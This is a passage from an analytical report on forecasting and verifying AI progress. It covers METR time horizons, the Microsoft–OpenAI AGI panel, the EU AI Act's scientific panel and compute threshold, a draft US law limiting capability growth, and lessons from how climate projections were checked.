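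So far, time horizons have grown faster than in the compute model's baseline, where they double about every seven months, or grow 3.3-fold in a year. METR's longest 50 percent horizon rose from about five hours in late 2025 to reportedly about 40 a year later, an eightfold increase, though METR changed its tasks in between. If the proportional rule still holds, compute for research and training must have grown about 1.75 times as fast as before. Otherwise, something else, such as reasoning training or AI's own help, has changed the relationship between compute and horizons.

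This counts against the baseline, and therefore the dates of 2029 and 2033, but not against the main claim about slowdowns. Nobody can test that claim until growth in compute slows. If time horizons then keep doubling as fast as before, AI labor is probably replacing compute. If the doubling time lengthens in proportion, the compute model will have passed its most important test. Outsiders would need figures for a company's total research compute, including experiments, to check this.

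## Panels whose findings change contracts or legal duties

Some findings about AI capability can affect contracts or legal duties, whereas no one owed money as a result when the AI Futures Project moved its forecast by five years. Under a 2025 agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI, an expert panel could have ended some of Microsoft's rights by confirming that OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI). A European Union panel can start a process that gives an AI developer new legal duties. In the United States, a draft law would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

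### The panel that was to verify AGI

Microsoft has invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI since 2019. For years, their partnership agreement said that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI alone could decide when that had happened, as Fortune (2025) reported. According to Futurism, which cited The Wall Street Journal, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thought his company was close to being able to declare AGI, while Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, doubted that anyone could achieve it.

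The companies announced new terms on 28 October 2025. In the text published by OpenAI (2025), OpenAI would still be the one to declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. The table shows what depended on AGI under those terms, and what the companies announced when they changed the agreement again six months later:

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
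| OpenAI's payments of a share of its revenue to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |
| Microsoft's license to OpenAI's models and products | Through 2032, but exclusive only until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
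| Sale of access to OpenAI's models for use in other software | Only on Microsoft's cloud until AGI | On any cloud |

The panel could not itself raise the question of whether OpenAI had built AGI. If OpenAI had done so and said nothing, the old terms would have stayed in force, and Microsoft would have had no financial reason to object.

In BG2's *All things AI w @altcap @sama & @satyanadella*, a podcast interview with the chief executives of OpenAI and Microsoft, the host Brad Gerstner assumed for illustration that OpenAI paid Microsoft 15 percent of its revenue, or $3 billion a year on revenue of $20 billion. Microsoft owned about 27 percent of OpenAI, so if the payments had stopped, it would have recovered roughly $0.8 billion of that $3 billion through the value of its stake. By this rough calculation, each year without payments would have cost Microsoft about $2.2 billion, and OpenAI's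 other owners would have gained the same amount.

Gerstner described the panel as a "jury" that the two companies would select and that would have to decide fairly quickly. Altman and Nadella did not correct him, and both called the process a good one but gave no further details. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* points out that the companies had not disclosed the panel's members, its criteria or even the definition of AGI. They also did not explain in their announcement what evidence the panel would see. It might have tested unreleased models itself or had to rely on whatever OpenAI submitted.

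Outsiders could not judge whether this panel would be fair. A panel chosen by two parties with opposite interests can still be fair, and commercial arbitration often uses such panels.

On 27 February 2026, a joint statement (OpenAI, 2026) confirmed that the definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged. Two months later, the companies amended the agreement. The announcement (OpenAI, 2026) describes the remaining payments as "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and does not mention the panel. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, takes this to mean that the clause is gone, and The Decoder reported the same. There is no public sign that OpenAI ever made a declaration of AGI for the panel to judge.

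The companies said that the new terms gave them greater predictability. They also had other reasons to renegotiate, including OpenAI's wish to sell through more cloud providers. But the new terms rely on a date and a cap on payments, which an accountant can check, so neither company has to worry about how a group of experts will interpret "AGI".

### What counts as most of the work

The 2019 contract between Microsoft and OpenAI became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. It defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (techyes.pages.dev, 2026).

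A panel would first have to decide how to measure "most". In an economy with 90 clerks who earn $40,000 a year and 10 surgeons who earn $400,000, an AI system that outperforms every clerk but no surgeon can do 90 percent of the jobs, which account for only 47 percent of the wages. OpenAI's lawyers would want to count jobs, and Microsoft's would want to count wages. The panel would also have to decide whether the system must outperform the average worker or the best one, and how much supervision a "highly autonomous" system can have.

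The choice of test matters as much. Claude Fable 5, for example, does far better on GDPval's office tasks than on the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects, so honest experts for each side could cite real results and reach opposite conclusions.

A later definition was based on profit. Willison recounts a report by The Information that, under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would reach AGI when its systems were able to generate about $100 billion in profits for its earliest investors. Profits are easier to measure than intelligence, but judging whether systems are able to generate them requires a forecast. Profits also depend on prices and competition, so a system with no rivals could meet the definition when a more capable one in a price war would not. It is unclear which definition the panel would have used.

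Altman has treated such terms loosely in public. The Decoder reports that he called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025. A few months later, he and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said they wanted to develop a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and would define what that means at that point. A company can set goals this way, but a panel applying a contract needs the definition before it sees the results.

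### Results close to the threshold

Even with a perfect definition, the panel's finding could be wrong by chance. Suppose both sides agree that a system has reached AGI if it outperforms professionals on more than half of all tasks of a certain kind. The panel tests the system on 200 such tasks, chosen at random, and it outperforms them on 54 percent. The 95 percent interval for its true success rate runs from 47 to 61 percent.

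This result is fine for a report on trends, where the writers can publish the range and add next year's figure later. A panel that has to answer yes or no needs a rule for doubtful cases, and in this example the rule decides the outcome. The system fails if OpenAI has to show that the true rate is above half, because it would need to win on about 57 percent of the tasks. It passes if Microsoft has to show that the rate is below half, because anything above about 43 percent is enough. Testing about 600 tasks would settle the question if the system still won on 54 percent, but it would not resolve a disagreement about whether these were the right tasks.

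The best rule depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. In the contract, a wrong "yes" would have hurt Microsoft about as much as a wrong "no" would have hurt OpenAI's other owners, so there was no obvious reason to favor either side. In public safety, the harms are less equal. A regulator that wrongly treats a model as dangerous makes the developer do unnecessary paperwork and testing, but many other people may suffer if the regulator misses a dangerous model.

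### The European Union's scientific panel

Under the EU's AI Act, a panel of independent experts can send a *qualified alert* to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose AI. The panel needs only reason to suspect that a general-purpose AI model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for a model with "systemic risk", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). A simple majority of the panel must support the alert, which must include a justification and the relevant facts.

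The AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to act, Agence Europe reports. An alert from the experts allows the Commission to demand documents from the developer, evaluate the model and request safety measures. The Commission can also make a binding decision to designate the model as having systemic risk, which requires the developer to assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks.

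Their access to information also depends on the Commission. One-third of the members, or 20 if the panel is full, can ask it to request documents from a developer. They must show that the request is necessary and proportionate, and the AI Office can refuse. This is still more access than the UN panel has. The European experts may also evaluate models for the Commission, which could give them results that no developer has published.

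The Commission opened applications in June 2025, seeking experts on general-purpose AI in particular. On 1 June 2026 it appointed 60 people for two-year terms (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). They include Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and José Hernández-Orallo, who both work on AI at the University of Cambridge. At least 80 percent of the members must come from countries in the EU, the European Free Trade Association or the European Economic Area, with no more than three from any one country. Members cannot work for a provider of general-purpose models or have a contract with one, and their declarations of interest are public.

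These rules deal with company money better than with national interests. A government that hopes to build up its own AI company may not want it to face extra duties, and every member state has at least one expert on the panel. Members must not take instructions from anyone, but their declarations will not show whether they sympathize with the government's position.

Six months after the panel's appointment, there is no public sign that it has issued a qualified alert, so nobody knows how much evidence a majority of its members will want before issuing one, or how often the AI Office will follow their advice.

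### Why a compute threshold goes out of date

The AI Act avoids some disputes about capability by using training compute as a stand-in. It presumes that a model has the "high-impact capabilities" that bring systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. A common rule of thumb gives the approximate number:

training compute ≈ 6 · *N* · *D*

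*N* is the number of parameters, the model's adjustable values, and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens comes to 9 × 10^24, just under the threshold, and training it on 17 trillion tokens would put it just over.

A developer knows these numbers and can count its operations more exactly. Outsiders often have to guess. If their estimate is 8 × 10^24 and could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the true figure is between 4 × 10^24 and 1.6 × 10^25, a range that includes the threshold. This uncertainty hardly matters for the largest models, which are now far above the threshold, but it matters for smaller ones.

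The larger problem is that the same amount of compute produces a more capable model every year. If algorithms keep improving at the rates the International AI Safety Report estimates, after two years a developer could match the capability of a model exactly at the threshold using between a quarter and a thirty-sixth of the compute. The presumption would not apply to the new model.

In such cases, the Commission can designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, using criteria such as its parameter count, training data size and number of registered users. The panel advises on these classifications and helps develop benchmarks and other ways to evaluate models. Its alerts are probably most useful here, because a developer whose model is below the threshold has little reason to point out that it is as capable as one above it.

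The Commission can also change the threshold, though the panel can only advise it. Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on the law's purpose. If the extra duties are meant for the most advanced models of the day, it should rise as developers use more compute. If they are meant for any model above a fixed level of danger, it should fall as algorithms improve. Choosing between these aims is a political decision, but measurements can show how far to move the threshold once the aim is chosen.

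### A limit on how fast capabilities grow

The SAFE AI Act, a draft US law, would cover the rate of AI progress as well as whether a particular model has crossed a threshold at a particular time. Two Democrats and one Republican in Congress released an outline of it on 19 November 2026. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, describes federal safety requirements for frontier models, with civil penalties and emergency powers to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger.

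*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) quotes the most unusual part of the later discussion draft, which would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, require companies to specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to model development. Under that wording, companies might propose the limits themselves. If so, they would have good reason to choose a measure on which they expect to improve slowly.

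CAISI would need a scale with meaningful intervals, tests that the best models cannot max out, and scores for models that companies have not released. The draft helps CAISI get those scores by placing government evaluators inside the companies. The tests would also have to stay the same. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, the apparent growth of time horizons since 2023 rose from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold a year. Under a fivefold limit, the revision alone would have made the same models illegal.

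Chance error is a bigger problem for a rate than for a single score, because a rate combines the errors of two scores. Suppose the limit is 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, about the current trend, and a company's best score rises by 16. If each score has a 90 percent margin of error of 3.2 points, as Claude Fable 5's does, and the errors are independent, the rise has a margin of about 4.5. The true rise could be anything from 11.5 to 20.5 points, so the regulator could not show that the company had broken the limit. To show that, the regulator would need a measured rise of more than 18.5 points.

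Checking more often makes this worse. Over six months the limit is 7 points but the margin of error is still 4.5, so only a rise of more than 11.5 points, equivalent to 23 points a year, would be clear evidence of a violation. Testing both models on the same tasks would cancel out some of the error.

Companies could also influence the result. A company that wants to appear slow benefits from a high score for its old model and a low one for its new model. It could spend months finding the best prompts and tools for the old model, then test the new one with hardly any preparation. Government evaluators could prevent this by testing both models with equal effort, if the company kept the old one running.

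A limit on inputs avoids most of these difficulties, since inspectors can count chips and computing hours. But it controls capabilities only indirectly, because better algorithms would still bring progress. It would also have to cover AI systems that do research, since they are an input. The draft has a separate provision for this, which allows CAISI to require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

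Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they would double five times by then, and the first models under a limit would have horizons 32 times as long as today's, which METR already has trouble measuring.

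## What the cases share, and how a panel could issue forecasts that can be checked

Any forecast of AI progress that outsiders can check needs a stable measure, just as a legal limit on progress would. The table compares what each case measured, how much access it had, and whether anyone has scored its forecasts.

| Case | Quantity assessed | Source of data | Access | Dated forecast of AI ability? | Scored? |
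|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Benchmark scores, task length | Epoch AI, METR | Published research | No | No |
| International AI Safety Report | Length of software tasks by 2030 | METR, OECD, surveys | Published research; developers comment on drafts | Yes, if the trend continues | Not yet due |
| METR's time horizon | Length of software tasks | Own tests | Public models, some early versions | Yes, for 2028 to 2031 | Not yet due |
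| Epoch Capabilities Index | General capability | 59 benchmarks | Mostly public models | Yes, weekly and for 2028 | One backtest |
| Two re-analyses | Reliability of the trend lines | Mostly METR | Published data | No | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | Hacking, biology, autonomy | Own private tests | Direct access to models | No | No |
| METR at Anthropic | Speed-up of AI research | Anthropic | Inside the company | No | No |
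| Field trials | Effect of AI on people's work | Measured work | Models available to participants | Predictions of the trials' results | Yes, mostly too optimistic |
| Forecasting panels | Benchmarks, revenue, events | Surveys | Public information | Yes | Partly |
| AI Futures Project | Arrival of AI that can do AI research | METR, own estimates | Public information | Yes | By the group itself |
| Compute model | Task length if compute slows | METR, press reports | Public information | Yes, for 2029 to 2033 | Not yet due |
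| OpenAI and Microsoft's AGI panel | Whether OpenAI had built AGI | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | No | No |
| EU scientific panel | Whether a model poses systemic risk | Research, developers' documents | Through the Commission | No | No |

The broad assessments agree that AI is improving fast, but they get most of their numbers from METR and Epoch AI, and they also draw on one another. According to the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*, the OECD's scenarios contributed to the International AI Safety Report. Hobbs and colleagues, who wrote the scenarios, thank that report's writing team for its input. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) cites both the safety report and METR's research. Their agreement shows that three groups of experts found the same evidence credible, but it can't reveal a mistake in that evidence. The UK institute's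 results on its own cyber tasks come closer to independent confirmation.

Evaluators with the best access tend to publish the least. The UK institute withholds its most dangerous tasks, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Developers usually require confidentiality in exchange for access, so this is unlikely to change unless a law gives evaluators stronger rights.

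Most people who make scorable forecasts have no official standing, which lets them move quickly. Lifland and colleagues rushed out their November forecast, warned that the modeling might contain errors and asked readers to correct any they found. A UN panel of 40 scientists could hardly do the same, but a report that the General Assembly requested is harder for a minister to ignore than a blog post.

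### The climate panel's fixed vocabulary

The IPCC, the UN's climate science body, has official standing and has long had to describe an uncertain future. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, gave its writers fixed meanings for words about probability:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
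| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

A separate scale, from very low to very high confidence, describes how good the evidence is and how far experts agree about it. Evidence is generally strongest when several independent lines of research give the same answer. By that standard, the close agreement among three AI assessments that rely on METR doesn't make the evidence robust.

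Writers following the note should also judge the certainty of a condition separately from the certainty of its consequences. Under that rule, the UN panel would have had to say how sure it was that task lengths would keep doubling.

Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it. They suggest that each writer record an estimate before discussion starts. If the UN panel did this and published the estimates without names, readers would see how much its members disagree.

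Janzwood notes in *Confident, likely, or both?* that the IPCC kept the 2010 rules unchanged despite criticism that its authors had applied them inconsistently. The likelihood terms are also too broad for scoring. If a panel calls an event "likely" and it doesn't happen, the Brier score is 0.44 if the panel meant 66 percent and 0.98 if it meant 99. Even under the IPCC guidance, exact probabilities are preferable when there is enough information, and an AI panel that wants others to score its forecasts should use them too.

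### How climate scientists checked old projections

*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001 with the warming that followed.

A climate projection has two parts. Modelers first assume that greenhouse gases and other influences will change the planet's energy balance by some amount, called the forcing. The model then calculates how much the planet will warm in response. A projection can therefore be wrong because emissions differed from what the modelers assumed or because the model's estimate of the response was wrong.

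Ten of the 17 projections matched the observed warming, within the margin of error. Four predicted too much and three too little. To separate the two kinds of error, Hausfather and colleagues calculated the response to forcing, both in the models and in the real world:

response = 3.7 · Δ*T* / Δ*F*

Here Δ*T* is the change in temperature and Δ*F* is the change in human-caused forcing. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds about 3.7 watts per square meter of forcing, so the formula gives the warming that would go with a doubling. On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections matched.

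The middle scenario of climate scientist James Hansen's 1988 projection overestimated later warming by about 54 percent, partly because it assumed that forcing would grow 27 percent faster than it did. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 to correct for that assumption gives 1.21, so the model's response was only about a fifth too strong, which is within the margin of error.

A projection can also be right by luck. Hausfather and colleagues gave each projection a skill score, on which 1 is perfect and anything below 0 is worse than predicting no change. J. M. Mitchell's 1970 projection scored 0.91 on temperature but 0.41 once they allowed for forcing. It left out every influence except carbon dioxide, so its forcing was too low, but it also overestimated how much temperature responds to forcing, and the two errors offset each other. An AI forecast could come true in the same way if a panel assumed too little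 compute and overestimated how much compute improves a model.

### What carries over to AI

For AI, compute can replace forcing, and capability can replace temperature. The compute model of time horizons already works like this. In the OECD's scenarios, Hobbs and colleagues instead specify how fast task lengths will grow, which is the outcome itself, so nobody can later put in the actual growth of compute and check whether the rest of the reasoning was right.

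AI forecasters also get results sooner than climate forecasters. Hausfather and colleagues left an IPCC projection from 2007 out of their main analysis because ten years was too short to judge it. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a year of progress is about twice the width of a leading model's 90 percent interval, so one year can be enough to show a clear change.

In other ways, AI is harder to forecast than the climate. Climate models rest on physics that scientists can test independently, whereas AI forecasts mostly extend patterns in past data. Forecasters have no accepted theory for predicting when those patterns will change sharply, so such a change would surprise them.

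The instruments for measuring AI progress are also less stable. Hausfather and colleagues could use five separate temperature records. The climate models gave air temperatures everywhere, while the records used water temperatures at sea, but other researchers had estimated that this mismatch affected the warming trend by about 7 percent. METR changed its tasks twice in 2026, and forecasters have no correction for those changes that is as well tested.

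Developers can also train for the measure or change a release date after reading a forecast, whereas the atmosphere doesn't react to being measured or forecast. Outsiders often can't check an assumption about training compute, while anyone can measure carbon dioxide in the air.

### A forecast that a panel could issue

Suppose the UN panel decides to publish a forecast in January 2027. It could use Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* and set these terms:

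- **Quantity:** the highest score of any publicly available model on 30 November 2027.
- **Test version:** the benchmarks that Epoch used in November 2026 and the new statistical method described by Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*.
- **Judge:** a university group with no member on the panel, which runs a saved copy of Epoch's code and publishes the result by the end of January 2028.
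- **If the test wears out:** the judge gives no result if the top model's 90 percent interval is more than 15 points wide, and the panel lists the forecast as unresolved.

If Epoch adds harder benchmarks, the judge can link the old and new versions by scoring the same models on both.

The forecast also needs a measure of compute that companies can't keep secret. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. Outsiders can look this figure up, but they can infer little from it about any one model because it covers all AI computing. A slowdown is a realistic possibility. Ma (2026), in *Stocks will tumble much further as AI investment will slow next year*, reports that the research firm Capital Economics expects AI investment to slow in 2027 and fall in 2028.

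The panel's forecast might look like this:

| | Compute growth continues | Compute growth slows |
|---|---|---|
| New capacity in the year to September 2027, compared with the year before | At least 1.5 times as much | Less than 1.5 times as much |
| Probability | 75% | 25% |
| Median top score | 188 | 183 |
| 80% range | 181–197 | 177–192 |

The first median is 188. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, and another year at the recent rate would add 14 points.

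The second takes more work. If companies add as much capacity in 2027 as in 2026, the total still grows because the older chips keep running, but by about 60 percent instead of 150. That is half the usual growth on a logarithmic scale. The index would then gain 7 points under the compute model's rule. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that better algorithms provide more than half of current progress, which would make the gain about 11. The midpoint is a gain of 9, which would bring the index to 183.

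The probabilities and ranges are judgments, and a real panel would have to explain its own. Here the upper ends of the ranges are further from the medians than the lower ends are, because forecasters' largest errors on benchmarks have mostly been underestimates. A score of 200 would be outside both ranges, and because the two conditions cover every possibility, the panel couldn't excuse this or any other miss by saying that its assumption had failed.

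### Comparing the panel with a simple trend

The judge should also score a simple extrapolation, so that readers can see whether the panel's forecast was more accurate. The panel has to choose the extrapolation rule beforehand. Extrapolating from the record of 174 gives 188, while Epoch's September trend line, calculated with the old method, reaches about 183 on the same date. The choice of rule matters as much here as the choice of compute scenario.

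Suppose the panel chooses the first rule, compute growth slows and the top score is 180. The trend misses by 8 points, and the panel's median for a slowdown misses by 3. A simple version of the climate researchers' skill score compares the errors:

skill = 1 − (panel's error / trend's error) = 1 − 3/8 ≈ 0.63

This gives the panel credit for understanding the effect of compute, but the panel also thought a slowdown was unlikely. The median of its two scenarios combined is about 187, which is off by 7. Most of that error came from the assumption about compute. Similarly, much of Hansen's error came from the assumption about forcing.

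If compute growth continues, the panel's median forecast is the same as the trend's. That is a reasonable result, since the forecasters in the 2022 tournament did not clearly beat a trend rule either. Governments would still learn from the panel how wide the range is and what a slowdown would change.

### How many forecasts it takes

It is hard to tell from a single result whether a panel's ranges are too narrow. If a well-calibrated panel publishes 20 forecasts with 80 percent ranges, about 16 of the ranges should contain the result. If the forecasts are also independent, the chance that 10 or fewer do is about 0.3 percent, so a count that low would be strong evidence of overconfidence.

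A panel that avoids the clear failure of 10 or fewer successes in 20 forecasts could still be badly overconfident. If its ranges contained the result only 60 percent of the time, it would still have more than 10 successes in about three of every four sets of 20.

AI results are also rarely independent. Suppose the 20 forecasts fall into five groups of four, and those in each group succeed or fail together. The chance that a well-calibrated panel has 10 or fewer successes then rises from 0.3 percent to about 6 percent. If all 20 succeed or fail together, the chance is 20 percent. Even with varied questions, a panel may therefore need most of a decade to build a convincing record.

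### Whether a panel should forecast at all

The main reason for a panel to forecast is that governments have to decide whether to take expensive precautions anyway. Without a panel's numbers, they will use a company's, a blogger's or their own guesses, often without knowing how accurate those forecasters have been.

Critics can reasonably fear that forecasts would politicize a panel. A government that wants to attract AI investment may prefer a high number, and one that wants to avoid regulation may prefer a low one. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), an Oxford plan written before the UN panel existed, would have let a council of 40 governments change the annual report's wording by a two-thirds vote. It argued that governments would take more notice of a report they had helped to approve. That may be true of a text about risks, but a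 forecast would no longer be the experts' own if governments voted on the number.

Another part of their plan would work better for forecasts. Any government on the council could record its disagreement in a footnote without changing the number. The UN panel already has an advantage here because its findings don't need government approval.

Governments can also obstruct a panel that makes no forecasts. In autumn 2025, two years into work on the IPCC's next assessment, governments again failed to agree on a timetable for it, according to Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is ‘unprecedented’ in IPCC history* (2025).

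A wrong public forecast can still damage a panel. Critics were attacking Hansen's projection 30 years after he made it. Hausfather and colleagues could defend his model because his paper had set out its assumptions about future forcing. This is a good reason for an AI panel to publish its assumptions about compute.

Official forecasts of rapid progress might also make companies and governments race harder. Companies already know how their unreleased models perform, so the panel would tell them little about their own progress. The risk is greater with governments, which know less and might conclude that they are falling behind. The panel could reduce this risk by forecasting the best score in the world instead of ranking countries. For dangerous abilities, such as designing biological weapons, it could give governments a sealed forecast and publish it after the target date. The public could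 then check the forecast, but could not use it before that date.

The objection that forecasts would go out of date before publication applies much more to long publication schedules than to short ones. The IPCC plans to release its next synthesis report by late 2029, and AI forecasts on such a schedule would be of little use. During a six-week delay, by contrast, the index would rise by less than two points, while the panel's ranges are at least 15 points wide. Time horizons would grow by about 30 percent if they double every 3.6 months.

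Morse and colleagues recommend reports every six months, with extra ones on urgent subjects. The UN panel could use its thematic briefs to update its forecasts twice a year, and have the judge score the old forecasts as well as the new ones. If the judge scored only the latest forecasts, the panel could replace every forecast that was going badly just before the target date.
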